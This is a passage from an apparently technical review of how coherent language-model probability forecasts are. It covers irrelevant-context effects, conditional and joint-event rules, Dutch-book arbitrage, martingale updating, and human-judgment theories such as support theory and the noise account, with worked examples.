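Andrews and Sarkar did test the effect of irrelevant remarks on forecasts. They placed a note from the person requesting the forecast between the share's past returns and the question. There were seven notes, each used in a separate version of the test. In them, the person:

- had coffee that morning
- has invested about 10% of their savings in the company
- is scared about what the share might do next
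- loves gambling and taking big risks
- feels "really optimistic about this"
- has a phone battery at 70%
- knows little about forecasting but has a gut feeling that the probability is around 70%

Without a note, a bettor could have made an average profit of about 0.002 per unit staked from gpt-oss-120b's forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar list statistically significant increases for every note except the one about gambling. The notes about a gut feeling and optimism had the largest effects, and irrelevant context could raise incoherence roughly tenfold. Random variation is unlikely to explain the increases, because without a note the model gave identical answers on all five runs 95% of the time.

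A small shift towards the number in the note would be enough to cause an increase this large. The forecasts for the four bins should sum to 1. If the note moves each forecast a twentieth of the way towards 0.7, the sum becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 2.8 = 1.09. A bettor who sells a quarter of a bet on each bin then collects 0.2725 and pays out 0.25 whichever bin the return falls into. The guaranteed profit of 0.0225 is about ten times the average profit without a note. The study doesn't show that this happened, and a shift towards the number can't be the whole explanation, because the note about coffee contains no number.

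The information objection partly holds for the two notes with the largest effects. The gut feeling is about whichever event the question is about, so in one session the person thinks the share has a 70% chance of falling into a certain bin, and in another a 70% chance of falling outside it. A forecaster who gives each opinion a little weight will produce forecasts that sum to more than 1, even though each follows from its prompt. "Optimistic about this" is ambiguous in the same way, because "this" could mean the share or the event the question is about. The person claims no expertise, so any shift should be small, but the resulting incoherence isn't purely an error of logic.

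The notes about the coffee and the phone battery both made the forecasts less coherent, even though they have the same meaning in every session and no connection with the share.

This experiment measures incoherence among the forecasts, not how far a note moves them. If an irrelevant note made the model more confident of a rise, and the model adjusted all 14 forecasts to match, the profit would still be zero. A full test of invariance would also compare each forecast with the one made without the note.

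An experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) is designed to separate the influence of a number from the information it carries. The model estimates a quantity after seeing a high or a low number. In one version the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and in another it attributes the same number to a reliable reference source. The influence of the number is

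[ln(estimate after the high number) − ln(estimate after the low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

A result of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. If the numbers are 100 and 400 and the estimates are 180 and 220, the influence is about 0.14. Subtracting the influence of the random numbers from that of the reliable source shows how well the model tells them apart. A good forecaster should score close to 0 for the random numbers and well above 0 for the reliable source. The same comparison would work for forecasting questions if one prompt mentioned a phone battery at 70% and the other gave an expert's estimate of 70%.

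## Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for the probability of one event assuming another happens. An example is "Given that the central bank cuts its interest rate this year, will unemployment go above 5% this year?" The assumed event, here the rate cut, is called the condition. A relevant condition should usually change the forecast, whereas an irrelevant remark should not.

The question "If the bank cuts its rate, will unemployment go above 5%?" resolves "yes" or "no" according to the unemployment figures if the bank cuts, and is void if it doesn't. The question "Will the bank cut its rate and unemployment go above 5%?" resolves "no" if there is no cut. A tester who recorded void questions as "no" would therefore be scoring the first question as if it were the second.

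Conditional forecasts are slow to yield evidence of accuracy because a question is voided if its condition isn't met. If each condition has a 5% chance of being met, only about one question in 20 will get a Brier score, but coherence tests can use all of them.

A conditional probability is not a claim about cause and effect either. Central banks tend to cut rates when the economy is weakening, so news of a cut is a reason to expect higher unemployment, even though the cut itself should help lower it. A forecaster can consistently believe both that unemployment is more likely to pass 5% in a year with a cut and that a cut would make passing 5% less likely.

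### Three rules

Let A be the rate cut and B be unemployment above 5%. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely ways the year could go.

| | Unemployment above 5% | Unemployment 5% or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank cuts its rate | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Bank does not cut | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

This forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.24 to both. Out of 100 cases, 30 would have a cut, and unemployment would pass 5% in 24 of those, so the probability of B given A is 24/30, or 0.8. Similarly, the probability of A given B is 24/40, or 0.6, and the probability of A given not B is 6/60, or 0.1.

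The product rule is P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). If a central bank cuts interest rates in 30% of cases and unemployment is high in 80% of those, then both happen in 24% of cases, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Bayes' rule comes from counting the same 24 cases starting with unemployment. Unemployment is high in 40% of cases and the bank cuts in 60% of those, which again gives 0.24. So P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). Testing whether forecasts satisfy this equation doesn't require a question about both events happening, but the two products can be equal and still differ from a direct forecast for both.

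The averaging rule, which Paleka and colleagues call ExpEvidence, uses the fact that any cut must come either with high unemployment or without it. Applying the product rule to each case and adding the results gives P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B). In this example, that is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Suppose the forecaster gives the rate cut a probability of 0.5 and keeps its other answers the same. The product rule fails, because 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.40 and the direct forecast for both events is 0.24. Bayes' rule fails by the same amount. The averaging rule also fails, because it still gives 0.3 for the cut and the forecaster gave 0.5.

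A bettor can turn the product-rule error into a sure profit with a conditional bet, which both sides cancel if the condition fails.

| Bettor's position | A and B | A without B | No A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a bet on B given A for 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0 |
| Sells 0.8 of a bet on A at 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Buys a bet on both for 0.24 | +0.76 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Total | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

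The first two positions together amount to selling a bet on both events for 0.40. The bettor buys that bet back for 0.24, making a profit of 0.16.

### How one wrong answer spreads

The next table starts from the coherent answers, raises one of them by 0.1, and shows how far each rule then misses.

| Answer raised by 0.1 | Product rule | Bayes' rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
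| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B given A | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| A given B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A given not B | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

If only one answer is wrong, the pattern of failures helps to locate it. A failure of the product rule alone points to the forecast that both events happen, while a failure of all three rules points to the forecast for A. A tester can't tell an error in B from an error in A given B, because both break the same two rules. Real forecasts usually contain several errors, which may cancel out.

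The rules multiply a conditional answer by the probability of its condition, so errors in that answer shrink. If A has a probability of 0.3, an error of 0.1 in the probability of B given A changes the product by only 0.03.

### Reversing the condition

People often confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. In 1982 the physician David Eddy described a woman with a 1% chance of breast cancer before a mammogram. The test detected 79.2% of cancers and gave a false alarm for 9.6% of women without cancer. By Bayes' rule, her chance of cancer after a positive result was about 7.7%. In Eddy's informal sample, about 95 of 100 doctors put it at around 75%, close to the probability of a positive result given cancer.

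Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people reasoned correctly in 16% of such problems when they were stated as probabilities and 46% when they were stated as counts of people. The table of 100 imagined years also uses counts.

A forecaster who made this mistake about the rate cut would give 0.8 to A given B instead of 0.6. Bayes' rule and the averaging rule would both detect the mistake. Under Bayes' rule, the two products should be equal, but one is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the other is 0.24. The product rule would not detect it because it doesn't use the probability of A given B. If A and B were equally likely, the two conditional probabilities would be the same and no test could detect the confusion.

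### Failure rates in models

Both models failed the 2023 Bayes' rule test by Fluri and colleagues more than half the time, and GPT-4's average score was 0.25. The score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so that difference must have been at least 0.06 on average. The published scores don't show how often a model reversed the condition.

Paleka and colleagues' Cond check tests whether forecasts follow the product rule, and CondCond extends the rule to three events. They left out a separate Bayes' rule check because their conditional checks already covered conditional probabilities. The table gives o1-mini's failure rates.

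| Check | Forecasting sites, log-market | News, log-market | Forecasting sites, frequentist | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 52% | 70% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 45% | 71% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 69% | 63% |

The model failed the Negation check about as often as the Cond check, so conditional questions were not clearly harder for it. With 200 sets from one source and 300 from the other, the gap of 25 percentage points between their Cond failure rates is too large to be chance, so a failure rate depends heavily on the questions as well as the model.

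The chance that three events all happen is often small, which leaves less room for a large gap between the product and the direct forecast. CondCond's lower log-market rates therefore don't show that three events are easier to forecast consistently than two. Under the Cond formula, for instance, a product of 0.05 and a direct forecast of 0.10 score 0.009 and just pass, although the forecast is twice the product.

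A newer measurement comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, whose researchers trained Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model on about 54,000 forecasting questions. They rewarded accuracy, not coherence. On the sets about events up to 2028, the average frequentist scores changed as follows:

| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.227 | 0.222 |
| CondCond | 0.256 | 0.258 |
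| ExpEvidence | 0.240 | 0.195 |

In the interest-rate example, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.38 to both events happening, when the product is 0.24, would score about 0.227 on Cond. Training hardly changed Qwen3-8B's Cond score, though it greatly improved the model's score on the And check, which doesn't require judging how strongly the events are connected. Qwen3-8B dates from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

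Andrews and Sarkar asked about joint events but not conditional ones. In the two-stock version of their test, they added 16 questions about combinations, such as both returns falling in the top bin. These raised the average guaranteed profit from gpt-oss-120b's forecasts by 0.0024 per unit staked, which is more than the profit in the basic test. Part of the rise could be automatic, since adding events can never lower the guaranteed profit. However, in a separate comparison with a fixed number of events, forecasts were still less coherent when the events had richer logical links.

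Conditional questions would fit into the same linear program. The tester would enter a payoff of zero for every outcome in which the condition fails.

### Choosing the events

Pairs of unrelated events make a weak test. If A has no bearing on B, then B given A has the same probability as B, so a model can overlook the condition and still pass. In the interest-rate example, by contrast, a model that overlooked the condition would give B given A a probability of 0.4, making the product 0.12 instead of 0.24. Fluri and colleagues chose events that were neither independent nor linked by an obvious cause, so that asking about either one given the other would be natural. Paleka and colleagues' relevance ratings remove some odd pairs, but two events can be on the same topic and still be independent.

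Very unlikely conditions cause a different problem, because the scores can miss a large contradiction. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.01, B given A a probability of 0.9, and A and B together a probability of 0.001. The first and third forecasts imply that the probability of B given A is 0.1, yet the model passes both checks, with a log-market score of 0.004 and a frequentist score of 0.08. Dividing the joint forecast by the forecast for A would reveal the conflict but also magnify rounding errors. If A has a probability of 0.02, rounding the joint forecast from 0.014 to 0.01 changes the implied conditional probability from 0.7 to 0.5. Conditions with moderate probabilities avoid both problems.

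Some conditions contain extra information. "Given that the bank's new governor cuts the rate" implies that the bank will have a new governor, which the plain question about unemployment doesn't mention. If the model didn't already know this, its conditional and unconditional answers are based on different facts and need not be consistent. The tester should include the same background in every question.

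A model might also read "if the bank cuts its rate" as a question about the effect of a cut, and answer 0.35 because cheaper borrowing supports employment. The product would then be about 0.11, while the direct forecast is 0.24. The model would fail the test even if 0.35 were a good answer to the causal question. Wording such as "Suppose we later learn that the bank cut its rate" makes the intended meaning clearer.

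### Forecasts that change over time

The averaging rule also applies to forecasts that change as news arrives. Suppose the forecaster will learn whether unemployment has passed 5% before the bank makes its decision. The forecast for a cut will then become 0.6 with probability 0.4, or 0.1 with probability 0.6, so its expected value is 0.3, the same as today's forecast.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, state the general requirement that a model's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after updating, weighted by how likely it thinks each update is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. A forecast may still change a lot, but the forecaster must not expect it to rise or fall on average.

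The rule that a forecast should equal the probability-weighted average of its possible later values is easy to misapply to questions with deadlines. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first half of the year and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance in the second half. The January forecast should be 0.19. In July, the forecast should be 0.10 if the event hasn't happened (a 90% chance) and 1 if it has (a 10% chance), which still averages 0.19. A tester who looked only at questions still open in July would see only the forecasts that fell and mistake the fall for a violation of the rule.

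A forecaster who breaks the rule is open to a Dutch book over time, a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster gives the rate cut a probability of 0.5 today, but will change it to 0.6 if unemployment is high and 0.1 if it isn't. A bettor sells the forecaster a bet on the cut for 0.50 and buys it back after the unemployment news, losing 0.10 if unemployment is high and gaining 0.40 if it isn't. The bettor also buys half a bet on high unemployment for 0.20, which gains 0.30 if unemployment is high and loses 0.20 if it isn't. The bettor makes a total of 0.20 either way.

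Reason and colleagues calculate the largest share of the forecaster's starting wealth that a bettor is guaranteed to win with such bets. For a yes-or-no event, this share is D/(1 + D), where D is the gap between the present forecast and the expected future forecast. If the gap is 0.2, the share is one sixth.

A model that answers conditional questions coherently might still overreact when an article reports that the condition has come true. A full test would therefore also put the possible news reports into the prompt and compare the new forecasts with the old one.

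He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested a related kind of updating, in which a model changes its mind while reasoning and no outside news arrives. They gave six models questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, among other tasks. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated how strongly the model believed in a "yes" at each stage. The researchers then fitted a straight line

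change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

and used the slope β₁ as the score. If the martingale property holds, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern the researchers call belief entrenchment.

When models reasoned step by step about the forecasting questions, the slope was positive in all 18 combinations of model and prompt, and statistically significant in 15. The average slope was 0.037 per step. If two questions start at 0.2 and 0.8, a slope of 0.037 widens the difference by about 0.02 per step. When two copies of a model debated the question instead, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was significant.

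Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings of starting beliefs are unlikely to explain the positive slopes, because a starting belief rated too high would appear to fall later, which lowers the slope. However, if reasoning raised every forecast by 0.1, the slope would be zero despite a clear violation, so the tester should also report the average change.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own answers shift its probabilities. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers visible. Those answers add no outside information, so the average probability of each option shouldn't drift as the list grows. On a commonsense question, Llama's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale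 property.

The team then fine-tuned the models so that their early probabilities matched the averages they would reach a few answers later. This greatly reduced the drift for both models on all three sets of questions. Llama's accuracy stayed close to its accuracy when asked directly.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, did not always improve. The table shows Llama's average mismatch, where lower is better. "Seed answers" are answers the team drew from the model separately and placed in the prompt.

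| Questions | Asked directly | Fine-tuned, one seed answer | Fine-tuned, five seed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| School science | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Common sense | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Kim and colleagues did not test how the models respond to news. A model that never changed its forecast would satisfy the martingale property perfectly, so a test of updating must also check that relevant evidence moves the forecast by about the right amount. Andrews cites work by Qiu and colleagues, who trained models to update on evidence. The models had applied Bayes' rule incorrectly, but they improved greatly after training on the predictions of a program that applied it correctly, and the gains carried over to new tasks.

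## Events split into parts

An election can have several possible winners, and a price can end the year in any of several ranges. The forecasts for these parts must be consistent with each other and with the forecast for the whole event. Unlike the averaging rule, the rules in this table don't require conditional questions.

| Relation | Example | Rule for the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | A, B or C wins the election, and nobody else can | The three sum to 1 |
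| Nested events | A wins by at least 5 points; A wins by at least 1 point; A wins | They never fall along the chain |
| "And" | A wins both Ohio and Michigan | No higher than the forecast for either state |
| "Or" | A wins Ohio or Michigan, or both | No lower than the forecast for either state |
| "Or" for events that exclude each other | Oil ends the year between $60 and $79.99, or at $80 or more | Equal to the sum of the two forecasts |

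Suppose a model gives candidate A a 0.6 probability of winning Ohio and 0.5 of winning Michigan. To be consistent, its forecast for winning both states must be between 0.1 and 0.5, and its forecast for winning at least one must be between 0.6 and 1. These two forecasts must also sum to 1.1, so if the model gives 0.4 to winning both states, it must give 0.7 to winning at least one.

A partition has to include every outcome exactly once. If the ranges are "$60 to $80" and "$80 to $100", a price of exactly $80 falls into both. If the questions name three candidates but a fourth could still enter the race, a sensible forecaster's three probabilities will sum to less than 1.

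A tester can ask about the same prices as ranges or as nested thresholds, and the two forms expose different errors. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to oil ending the year at $60 or more, and 0.3 to $80 or more. These forecasts imply 0.2 for a price below $60, 0.5 for a price from $60 to just under $80, and 0.3 for $80 or more. Probabilities derived this way always sum to 1, but they can be negative. If the model had given 0.9 to $80 or more, the middle range would have a probability of −0.1, and the nested check would detect this error. When the tester asks about each range separately, the three forecasts may not sum to 1, so they can reveal that the model gives the ranges too much or too little probability in total.

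### How people judge the parts

The best-known error of this kind is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983. Their participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In some versions, more than 80% ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the combined description cannot be more probable.

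Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews later experiments that removed such ambiguities. When people bet on the statements, or could choose the "but not" version, the error rate fell to between 10% and 50%. When they estimated how many women out of a group would fit each description, it was typically between 20% and 40%.

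People commit the fallacy even without a misleading story. Costello and Watts analysed the answers of 83 people who judged 12 pairs of weather conditions in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold". The "and" answer was too high in 49% of cases, and the "or" answer was too low in 51%.

In a second experiment, 66 people judged nine pairs of conditions and also answered questions about combinations such as "cold and not windy", which let the researchers compare events with their parts. In the table, A and B are the two conditions, and the excess is in percentage points.

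| Whole event | Parts | Excess of the parts over the whole |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and B; A and not B | 26.5 |
| B | A and B; B and not A | 26.2 |
| A or B | A; B and not A | 25.4 |
| A or B | B; A and not B | 22.5 |
| A or B | A and B; A and not B; B and not A | 48.7 |

The total people gave to "A or B" therefore depended on how the questions grouped the outcomes. Splitting the event into three parts instead of two roughly doubled the excess.

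The errors were even larger in Huang and colleagues' election survey. Imannezhad and colleagues added up each person's probabilities for the four ways Trump and Biden could split two states. Each total should have been 1, but the totals were off by 1.25 on average. Since a total can't be more than 1 too low, some must have been 2.25 or higher.

### Support theory and unpacking

Support theory treats a probability judgment as a comparison of the evidence for an event with the evidence for its alternative. It explains the excess by what a description brings to mind. "An accident" and "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer description reminds people of possibilities they might have overlooked. Psychologists call listing an event's parts in this way unpacking. Tversky and Koehler reported in *Support Theory* (1994) that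 unpacking an event raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. They also found a larger excess in judgments of probability than in judgments of frequency.

For example, suppose a voter can think of evidence of strength 3 for each of three candidates, A, B and C. When a question asks only about A, the voter thinks of the rivals vaguely as "someone else" and finds evidence of strength 4 for them instead of 6. The voter then judges the probability of A to be 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43. The same happens with B and C, so the three probabilities sum to 1.29.

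The voter gives 4/7, or 0.57, to "A will not win", so the probabilities of A winning and not winning still sum to 1. When the question names the rivals, the voter recalls all the evidence for them and gives "B or C will win" 6/(6 + 3), or 0.67. Listing the rivals should therefore produce a higher probability than saying A will not win, even though both wordings describe the same event.

### The noise account

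Costello and Watts attribute the same excess to random errors in how people read their memories, without assuming that the description changes the evidence. If a person misreads each remembered case with probability d, their average estimate for an event with probability q is (1 − 2d)q + d, as for negation pairs. This is the share of cases they correctly read as the event, q(1 − d), plus the share they mistake for it, (1 − q)d.

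Suppose there are n possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Their true probabilities sum to 1, so the average estimates sum to

(1 − 2d) × 1 + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d

On average, the estimates sum to 1 for the two outcomes of a negation pair, 1 + d for a three-way partition and 1 + 2d for a four-way partition. For instance, if d is 0.1 and three candidates have true chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average estimates are 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, which sum to 1.10. The sum exceeds 1 because chances below 0.5 are overestimated, and any underestimate of a chance above 0.5 is too small to offset this.

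The same algebra predicts that estimates for two parts of any event will add up to d more than the estimate for the whole, and that estimates for three parts will add up to 2d more. The weather results match this well. The excess averages 25.2 points in the four two-part comparisons and is 48.7 points in the three-part comparison, nearly twice as much, which implies that d is about 0.25. Costello and Watts intend d to stand for noise from any source, so this value doesn't require people to misread a quarter of their memories, which seems unlikely.

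The account also predicts that the errors will cancel in P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should average zero. The average was 0.7 points in the first experiment and −3.9 in the second. For the second experiment, Costello and Watts pooled this expression with another that should also average zero but averaged 3.8, and the pooled average was almost exactly zero. However, if the answers are treated as independent, −3.9 and 3.8 are each more than three standard errors from zero, so the errors cancelled less completely within each expression than in the pooled average.

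Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy. The average estimate for "A and B" is never higher than the average for A, but individual estimates vary, so the estimate for "A and B" is sometimes higher. This should happen most often when the two probabilities are close. If they are equal, each estimate is equally likely to be the higher one, so the simple version of the account allows a fallacy rate of at most 50%. Costello and Watts attribute the higher rate in the Linda problem to ambiguities in the task.

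They also found that people with noisier answers committed the fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the researchers estimated each person's noise from the same answers. A high answer for "A and B" raises both the noise estimate and the number of fallacies.

Misreading does not explain the results of Huang and colleagues' survey as easily. Even if people misread half of all cases, so that their answers carried no information, their four estimates would average 0.5 each and sum to 2. That exceeds the correct total by 1, but the average gap was 1.25. A constant rate of misreading therefore could not account for the whole gap, though widely scattered answers could make up the difference because the gap ignores direction.

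### Early language models

The Bayesian sampler, a related account of human judgment, is based on caution instead of misreading. A person who remembers k occurrences in n cases adds β imaginary cases for the event and β against it, then estimates its probability as (k + β)/(n + 2β). The average estimate is again (1 − 2d)q + d, with d now equal to β/(n + 2β), so the account predicts the same sums. With ten remembered cases and one imaginary case on each side, d is 1/12, and the estimates for a three-way partition sum to about 1.08.

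The two accounts differ on how much a person's repeated answers should vary. Costello and Watts's misreading model gives every event the same variance. In the Bayesian sampler, the variation comes from small samples and is greatest when the event's probability is near 0.5.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for both patterns in language models. The models' judgments broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. When the researchers asked about the same event repeatedly, the models' answers varied most when they averaged near the middle of the scale, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths took this as support for a link with the Bayesian sampler, but the support is fairly weak because answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary, whatever produces them.

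### Testing the accounts on newer models

Both theories can be applied to the label questions in *Beyond Calibration*, since exactly one of three labels applies to each item. Jev's probabilities for the three labels sum to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. If the noise account is right, d must be about 0.141, and the formula then predicts how Jev's other answers should be related. This calculation combines Costello and Watts's formula with Li, He and Li's averages, and appears in neither paper.

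| Combination of answers | Jev's average | Noise account, d = 0.141 | Support theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three labels added together | 1.141 | 1.141 (used to set d) | Above 1 |
| "Either of two labels" minus those two labels | −0.137 | −0.141 | Below 0 |
| "X" plus "either of the other two" | 1.004 | 1 | Above 1 |
| "X" plus "not X" | 1.054 | 1 | 1 |
| "Either of the other two" minus "not X" | −0.050 | 0 | Above 0 |

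The noise account fits the first three rows closely, but its errors on the last two are larger than chance can explain. Both errors come from the questions with "not", whose answers aren't shifted towards 0.5 as the others are.

The five rows are weaker evidence than they might seem, because they all come from three averages (for a single label, for "either" and for "not"). One of these averages sets d, which leaves one successful prediction and one failure.

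Individual answers are also a problem for the noise account. With a constant d of 0.141, an impossible event would get an average estimate of 0.141 and a certain one 0.859. Jev's answers run from 0.01 to 0.99, and they barely change when the question is repeated, so the extreme ones aren't due to chance. A misreading rate that was higher on difficult items would allow extreme answers on easy ones and still produce the same sums, but it would only describe Jev's errors, not explain them.

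Support theory does worse. It correctly predicts that the probabilities of the three labels will sum to more than 1, but it also predicts that naming the two alternatives will raise their probability compared with "not X" (the unpacking effect), and in Jev naming them lowered it. The test is not entirely fair to the theory, because every prompt began by defining all three labels, so naming two of them in the question may have added nothing new. But if the definitions had fully unpacked the alternatives, the three probabilities should have summed to about 1.

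Neither theory of human judgment fits Qwen3.8-27B. Its first-token probabilities for the three labels sum to 0.71 on average, and to less than 1 on 132 items. The noise account could produce this only with a negative rate of misreading, and support theory predicts a sum above 1. Qwen's "either" answers were also 0.063 lower than its "not" answers, the reverse of an unpacking effect. Qwen's general lean towards "no" describes these results better. When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers, it gave a single label 0.342 on average, so the three would sum to about 1.03.

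The same questions contain nested events. If the label is "neutral", it can't be "entailment", so "the label is neutral" can't be more probable than "the label is not entailment". Jev broke this kind of rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen in 14.5%.

### Election and price forecasts

Imannezhad and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Huang's participants on "and" and "or" questions about the 2020 election, such as whether Biden would win both Ohio and Missouri.

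| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" answers higher than at least one of the two events | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" answers lower than at least one of the two events | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of the "and" errors that were higher than both events | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Average gap between the four-way total and 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |

GPT-5's four-way totals were almost perfect, but nearly a fifth of its "and" answers contradicted its answer about a single state. For nearly all the "and" questions, the single-state answers had already dropped out of the model's context, which may explain the contradictions. Knowledge of the election result does not explain them, because they also occurred in the version about the 2028 election, where the error rates were lower, at 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or".

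Simulated participants who made more "and" errors also made more "or" errors, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism causes both kinds of error in GPT-5, possibly one resembling an early "quantum" model of judgment, in which thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next. They acknowledge that the low error rates make this hard to test.

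Arithmetic could also produce the correlation. When a model's answers satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), the two errors always occur together. If the model misjudges the overlap and puts P(A and B) 0.05 above P(A), its P(A or B) must be 0.05 below P(B).

Asking the questions in separate sessions again gave much worse results. Yuan and colleagues found a mean squared partition error of 0.224 for GPT-5.1 with search. This corresponds to a typical miss of 0.47, as when the probabilities in a partition sum to 1.47 or 0.53 instead of 1.

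| GPT-5.1's errors | Prediction-market questions | Dataset questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition, mean squared error | 0.120 | 0.328 | 0.224 |
| Partition, typical miss | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Nested events, average drop per link | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.019 |

Market questions had larger errors than dataset questions on negation pairs, but smaller errors on partitions. The number of alternatives could explain this difference, because a small bias towards 0.5 adds up over many parts. In the noise account, a d of 0.16 doesn't change the average sum of a negation pair but raises that of a five-way partition to 1.48. The published averages can't confirm this explanation, because they don't separate partitions by size or show whether the totals were too high or too low. Most of the partition error does seem systematic, since averaging ten runs reduced it by only 21%, compared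 with 76% for negation pairs.

The average error for nested events is only 0.019, but that could mean a drop of 0.10 in about one link out of five. Yuan and colleagues illustrate such a drop with a candidate who gets a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%.

The nested check also misses many errors if the thresholds are far apart. Suppose two forecasts each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If their averages are 0.40 and 0.42, they will be in the wrong order about 39% of the time. If the averages are 0.40 and 0.60, this will happen about 0.2% of the time, although the forecasts are just as noisy. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of thresholds as much as the forecaster's coherence.

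*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, which the averaging rule also uses. The parts were hidden facts that the model had to infer from the context. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Persistent errors were specific to particular items and unrelated to how long the model reasoned.

### Joint events across stocks and days

Joint events divide outcomes more finely. In Andrews and Sarkar's two-stock test of gpt-oss-120b, the probabilities of the four combinations that share a bin for stock A must sum to the forecast for that bin. Questions about two stocks raised the guaranteed profit, and so did questions linking returns on different days.

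In the comparison with a fixed number of questions, every set had eight questions, four about stock A's bins and four about combinations. In a "linked" set, the four combinations all belonged to the same one of A's bins and together covered it. In a "dispersed" set, each combination belonged to a different bin.

For example, a model might give a probability of 0.20 to stock A landing in its lowest bin, and 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.06 to the four combinations that make up that bin. Those four probabilities sum to 0.24 rather than 0.20. In a linked set, a bettor can buy a fifth of a bet on the bin and sell a fifth of a bet on each combination, for a guaranteed profit of 0.008. A dispersed set contains only one of these combinations, whose probability is well below 0.20, so the conflict can't be detected within that set.

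For two stocks, the profit was 0.00097 higher for linked sets than for dispersed ones (95% confidence interval 0.00081 to 0.0012). In a similar comparison across two days, it was 0.0021 higher (0.0019 to 0.0023). The two-day effect is not clearly stronger, because its extra equation involves three forecasts instead of five, and the same mismatch produces a higher profit when it involves fewer forecasts. Measured by the mismatch itself, the differences are roughly 0.005 for two stocks and 0.006 for two days.

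The answers to a linked set must satisfy one more equation than the answers to a dispersed set, so linked sets expose more of the incoherence already in the answers. These comparisons don't show that the model forecasts worse when questions are linked. The linked and dispersed sets for two stocks draw on the same 16 combinations, and a model that answers each question in its own session has no information about which set the question belongs to.

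The prompt did affect the forecasts. When it included the past returns of two stocks, even answers about just one of them were less coherent than in the basic test. Forecasts of the next day's return were more coherent when the prompt mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned two, so the effect of linking days is clearest when every prompt covers the same number of days.

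## How the way of asking changes the result

A coherence score depends on both the model and the procedure for questioning it. GPT-5's probabilities summed to almost exactly 1 within a single conversation, while GPT-5.1 made much larger errors in separate sessions, but the two tests differed in too many ways to explain the gap. Other experiments change only one part of the procedure and keep the model and questions the same, which shows how much of a violation comes from the procedure.

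### First-token and stated probabilities

*Beyond Calibration* put the same 480 negation pairs to Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. To get first-token probabilities, it asked for a one-word answer and took the 100 most likely next words. It then added up the probabilities of "yes" and of "no" in their various spellings, and divided the "yes" total by the sum of the two totals. To get stated probabilities, it asked the model to write out both probabilities as numbers.

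| | First-token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average negation gap | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of a pair | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Both probabilities above 0.5 | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Both probabilities below 0.5 | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

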